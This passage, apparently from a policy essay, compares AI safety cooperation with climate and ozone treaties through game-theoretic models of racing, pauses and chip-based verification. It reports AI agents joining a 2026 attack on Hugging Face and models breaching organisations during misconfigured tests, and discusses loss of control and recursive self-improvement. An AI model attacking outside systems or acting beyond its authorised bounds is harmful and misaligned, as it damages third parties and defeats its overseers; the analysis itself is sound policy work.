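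Bowkis and colleagues do not show how often such errors would occur, and they propose research that might reduce them. Their paper does not contradict the experiments with the ten failures. Both papers accept that AI can help when a good test exists, but they differ on how likely methods developed on measurable failures are to work on failures that people cannot measure.

A pause might give researchers time to find out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a steady rate whatever the companies do, so a long enough pause always lets it catch up. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work may need advanced models or may itself make models more capable. In that case, a pause could also slow the search for a substitute.

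Preventing the AI failures that developers can already measure looks fairly similar to replacing CFCs, because the substitutes are cheap, though imperfect. Nobody has yet demonstrated a safe substitute for systems more capable than people, even an expensive one. States that want to avoid the risk from such systems would have to delay them or give them up, which is more like cutting emissions before clean energy existed.

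### Whether the cost rises with capability

If safety became more expensive as models improved, today's low costs would be a poor guide to future costs. Sun and colleagues trained models of very different sizes, so their results offer a rough check on whether costs rise with size. The scores below are from a test of general knowledge.

| Parameters | Score before safety training | Score after | Change |
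|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.4 | 40.0 | −1.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.6 | 50.4 | +1.8 |
| 14 billion | 67.7 | 64.6 | −3.1 |
| 671 billion | 86.6 | 85.3 | −1.3 |

The loss does not grow steadily with model size, although four models and one test are too few to rule out a trend. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell while its models became more capable. So far, there is little evidence that models lose more capability to safety training as they improve.

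The cost of security and checking seems to be rising. OpenAI tightened its security because its models had become better at breaking into computers, and a model that could not attack Hugging Face would have needed less monitoring. Bowkis and colleagues expect checking to become harder too, because more capable models produce more complicated work and have more ways to misbehave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the August pause that he expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

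Developers also lose more by delaying a release as models become more valuable. A company that delays a chatbot by a month loses some subscriptions, but it could lose its lead if the delayed model can do much of its research. Developers may therefore be most tempted to release a model early when they have the least evidence that it is safe.

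## Which strategic problem AI safety poses

A developer that expects a rival to release first has a further reason to hurry. Climate negotiators face no close equivalent, because a country that delays its emissions cuts gains no control over countries that make theirs. But AI also differs from climate change in ways that could make agreement easier.

### AI and climate on four features

| | Climate | Advanced AI |
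|---|---|---|
| Actors that matter | Dozens of large emitters | Two leading states and a few companies |
| Harm to the actor itself | A small part of the damage from its own emissions | Possibly everything it has, if people lose control of a system |
| Power over rivals from moving first | Little | Possibly decisive |
| Whether others can check restraint | Mostly, from fuel use and visible plants | Partly, from chips and data centres, but developers can hide their best models |

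Having fewer actors makes cooperation easier on AI than on climate. Going from ten countries to two raises the lowest benefit at which free-riding occurs from a tenth of the cost to half of it, so free-riding occurs over a much narrower range of benefits.

Countries may also have less reason to free-ride on preventing an AI catastrophe than on cutting emissions. Although the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, the victims of a worldwide catastrophe could include every American, which may outweigh anything the country hoped to gain by going ahead. Smaller AI harms are more like emissions. If a criminal uses a company's model to attack a hospital, the company loses some reputation, but the hospital bears most of the damage.

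The other two features make cooperation harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that fear of a rival's decisive lead could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners on safety. It also predicts that a race would promote secrecy, which would make restraint harder to check.

### Two parties and a risky decision

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) models the decision to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still. At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, some people had described this decision as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither went ahead. Others at the meeting disagreed, so Conitzer worked out when the description is right.

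Each of two parties chooses whether to start a process of self-improving AI. Starting is worth 1 to the party that does it and nothing to the other, and it does an expected damage of *r* to both. If the damages add up, each party loses 2*r* when both start. At the other extreme, self-improving AI either ends humanity whoever builds it or never does, so a second process adds no danger and each party loses only *r* when both start. The table gives one party's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

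| | *r* = 1/4, damages add up | *r* = 3/4, damages add up | *r* = 3/2, damages add up | *r* = 3/2, damages do not add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only this party starts | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the other starts | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | Both gain by starting | Prisoner's dilemma | Neither wants to start | Coordination problem |

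When damages add up, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the other does, so each starts if *r* is below 1. If both start, they are better off than if neither had started only if *r* is below 1/2. With additive damages, holding back is a public good, because a party that holds back gives up 1 and benefits each party, including itself, by *r*. The first three columns correspond to the three ranges in the ten-country example, with two countries instead of ten.

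In the last column, neither party wants to be the only one to start. But if the other has started, joining raises a party's payoff from −1.5 to −0.5. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, those would be enough to burn the house down, so the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He suggests that both could end up burning large candles out of habit, if they had always lit tiny ones and one day the shops sold only large ones.

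He expects the truth to lie between the two extremes. In one intermediate case, the second process adds half as much damage as the first.

| | Damages add up fully | Second adds half | Second adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain by starting | *r* below 0.5 | *r* below 0.67 | *r* below 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | Never |
| Coordination problem | Never | 1 to 2 | Above 1 |
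| Neither wants to start | Above 1 | Above 2 | Never |

The less danger a second process adds, the less the parties need penalties and the more they need confidence in each other. They also need to agree on the risk. If one party thinks *r* is 1/4, it will start regardless of what the other does. In the version where damages do not add up, a second party that thinks *r* is 3/2 will then start too, so the more optimistic party's decision leads both to start.

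Agreement on *r* seems far off. At the October meeting, members of Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense, and they proposed very different ones, from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not send probes across the universe. Conitzer thinks they differed because they imagined different outcomes, and he doubts that anyone yet has a clear framework for comparing those outcomes.

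### A public good or a race

The research project AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's classification of public goods to superintelligence, assuming that governments would lead its development. Protecting the climate depends on the total effort of all countries. Technical safety research is more like defending the Earth against an asteroid, because one country's success can protect everyone, and that country may have enough reason to pay for the research alone. Keeping countries from using AI to seize power over others depends on mutual restraint, as does preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

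The research part of AI safety looks easier than cutting emissions. If one laboratory publishes a cheap way to make models safer, every other laboratory can use it. Blomquist and colleagues add that the great powers may be a "privileged group", one that gains enough from safety to provide it whatever others contribute. But the researchers warn that great powers acting separately could still provoke one another into racing. States may also hesitate to share safety research that would help a rival build stronger models.

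Restraint may be harder to achieve than emissions cuts. *Why AGI is not like climate change* ranks each outcome from 1 to 4 for two players and for humanity. In the long run, a stable climate is best for all three. With AGI, mutual restraint is best for humanity but only second best for each player, who would prefer to win alone. Unlike a climate free-rider, which wants others to act, an AGI racer wants others to stop so that it can overtake them. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a party that expects to win might prefer the race to any agreement that shared the gains.

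A small change to Conitzer's game shows how much worse this can be. When *r* is 3/2 and damages add up, neither party wants to start. Suppose a party that stays out while the other starts also loses 1 because its rival has become more powerful. Staying out then gives it −2.5, while joining in gives it −2. The fear of falling behind has created a coordination problem where the parties previously had no reason to start. This doesn't happen with coal, because a country's reasons to burn it don't grow much when its neighbour burns more.

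The objection depends on the prize being real, as the blog post concedes. A state that loses control of its system wins nothing, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma but rejects the payoffs they assume. It argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. But governments act on the prize they perceive, so a mistaken belief in an easy victory would be enough to start a race.

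### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be before self-interested states stopped racing to superintelligence. Each of two states either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins this way has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI experts. Pausing removes the danger. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states *C*.

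If its rival pauses, a state will pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

Here *q* is a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. The larger *σ* is, the less a state can count on extra speed to win. A similar formula gives the higher value of *C* at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these values.

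| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

Below the first value both states race, and above the second both pause. Between the two, they pause if they trust each other and race otherwise. If the states are unequal in strength, one may pause while the other races. For example, under the first row's conditions, if the leader has a 90% chance of winning and *C* is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races because that is its best hope of catching up.

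Clearer evidence of harm can make more difference here than in the climate treaty model, where doubling the perceived harm left the treaty with three members. In the first row, a race is certain when *C* is 1, but raising *C* to 2 means two states could avoid it if they trust each other.

In this model, however, two states that both pause give up only speed, and one of them still wins the race safely. A state that had to give up superintelligence for decades would lose much more. The model also assumes that the states agree on *C* and that the race ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues suggest extending it to more than two states, which they expect would make a pause harder.

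The paper suggests that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cites opinion polls, the 2023 declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in England, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. A government can sign a declaration without giving up much, so this evidence can't show whether its *C* is close to 1.6. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

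### When companies slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh study when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the leading company's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. Each company can watch the other and change speed at any time.

In the earlier invented example, a year of a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50%, and a year of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 40%. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as capability can, and that the yearly risk stays the same however far capability gets ahead of safety. If both companies slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of 5% a year, which is half the difference between 50% and 40%. A company that slows alone gives up 25% a year, which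 is half of 50%.

| Yearly risk of disaster | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race |
| 5% to 25% | Both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects |
| Above 25% | They can slow down together, and a permanent race is no longer stable |

The middle row resembles the range in which countries free-ride, but here the companies can avoid that outcome. Each slows down because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. Barrett doubted that countries would punish a climate free-rider by polluting, but the threat to race is credible because a company's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

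An outcome that suits the companies may still be terrible for everyone else. Both would race if the yearly risk of disaster were 4%, even though the chance of disaster over ten years would be about one in three. They would do so because they weigh the risk only against their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to society would slow down more readily.

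Secrecy makes slowing down harder, because a company can build up a lead inside its laboratory before its rival finds out. If the companies in this example also discount future profits at 20% a year and the yearly risk is 10%, they can keep to the slower pace only if new capabilities stay hidden for no more than about 20 months. At a yearly risk of 6%, the limit is four months. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time before rivals find out.

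### Checking a pause while computing power grows

States face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so each country's computing power doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the gap had not changed.

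Gan gives each country 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 in an open race. If the other country catches it in time, the result is an open race. With a chance *p* of being caught, breaking out does not pay when

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* ≤ 2.5

so a 32% chance of detection is enough. But as the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to have that chance of finding a breakout in time. Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. In the main example, the cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months.

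| | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Responding to a breakout takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

The last row shows a risk in relying on the small number of actors. Two countries can reach an agreement more easily than two hundred, but if they are closely matched, each has little time to react when the other cheats. By contrast, a country that breaks a climate pledge saves some money, and the others have years to decide how to respond.

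Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the exact months are not forecasts. The model also treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that broke out at the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. Greater danger can also weaken deterrence. In a version where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart does not deter one until safety research has made racing less deadly.

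AI chips could do some of the checking. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a security processor that would sit beside each AI chip, prove what the chip had done and enforce limits on what it could do. Rival countries could design it together, or each could supply its own and require both processors to agree. Inspectors would watch the factories and test a sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

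This would work better against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, than against theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. Inspectors would also have to track AI chips that lack the processor, in case a country stockpiled them.

### What governments did after the 2026 break-ins

The break-ins of 2026 made one kind of AI harm much easier to see and to trace to particular companies. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. If hard-to-see harm had been the main obstacle to strong rules, governments should have become more willing to impose them after these incidents, whereas if the main obstacle was rivalry,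 they should have avoided anything that might slow their own companies.

The US federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press, but nobody can enforce it in court. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

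On 25 September the United States also announced that it had agreed with China to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. These talks do not oblige either country to limit the AI it builds.

The binding rules that existed elsewhere were not responses to the break-ins. By April 2026 New York had finalised its RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A European Union law came into force on 27 July, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which was too soon for the law to have been a reaction. It bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, and postpones the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In Britain, the government's September update on AI listed no bill on the most advanced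 models, and a parliamentary committee called for one a week later.

These laws bind companies, but neither the accord nor the dialogue binds states to one another as a treaty would. This fits the rivalry explanation, since the two countries with the most to lose by slowing down chose the weakest commitments. It also fits an explanation based on domestic politics, because the Trump administration opposed many other kinds of regulation too. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Like the German shipowners who already paid for their emissions, it may have wanted its competitors to bear the same costs.

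A few months is too short a time to settle the matter. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol more than two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, and they took three and a half years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement. The break-ins were also much less serious than the loss of control that worries researchers most. They showed that AI agents can attack outside systems, but not how likely a catastrophe is, so governments could still disagree about *r* or *C* as much as before.

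The voluntary steps could lead to binding ones or substitute for them. Countries agreed to binding limits on CFCs two years after the Vienna Convention, but more than thirty years after the climate convention, they still choose their own targets.
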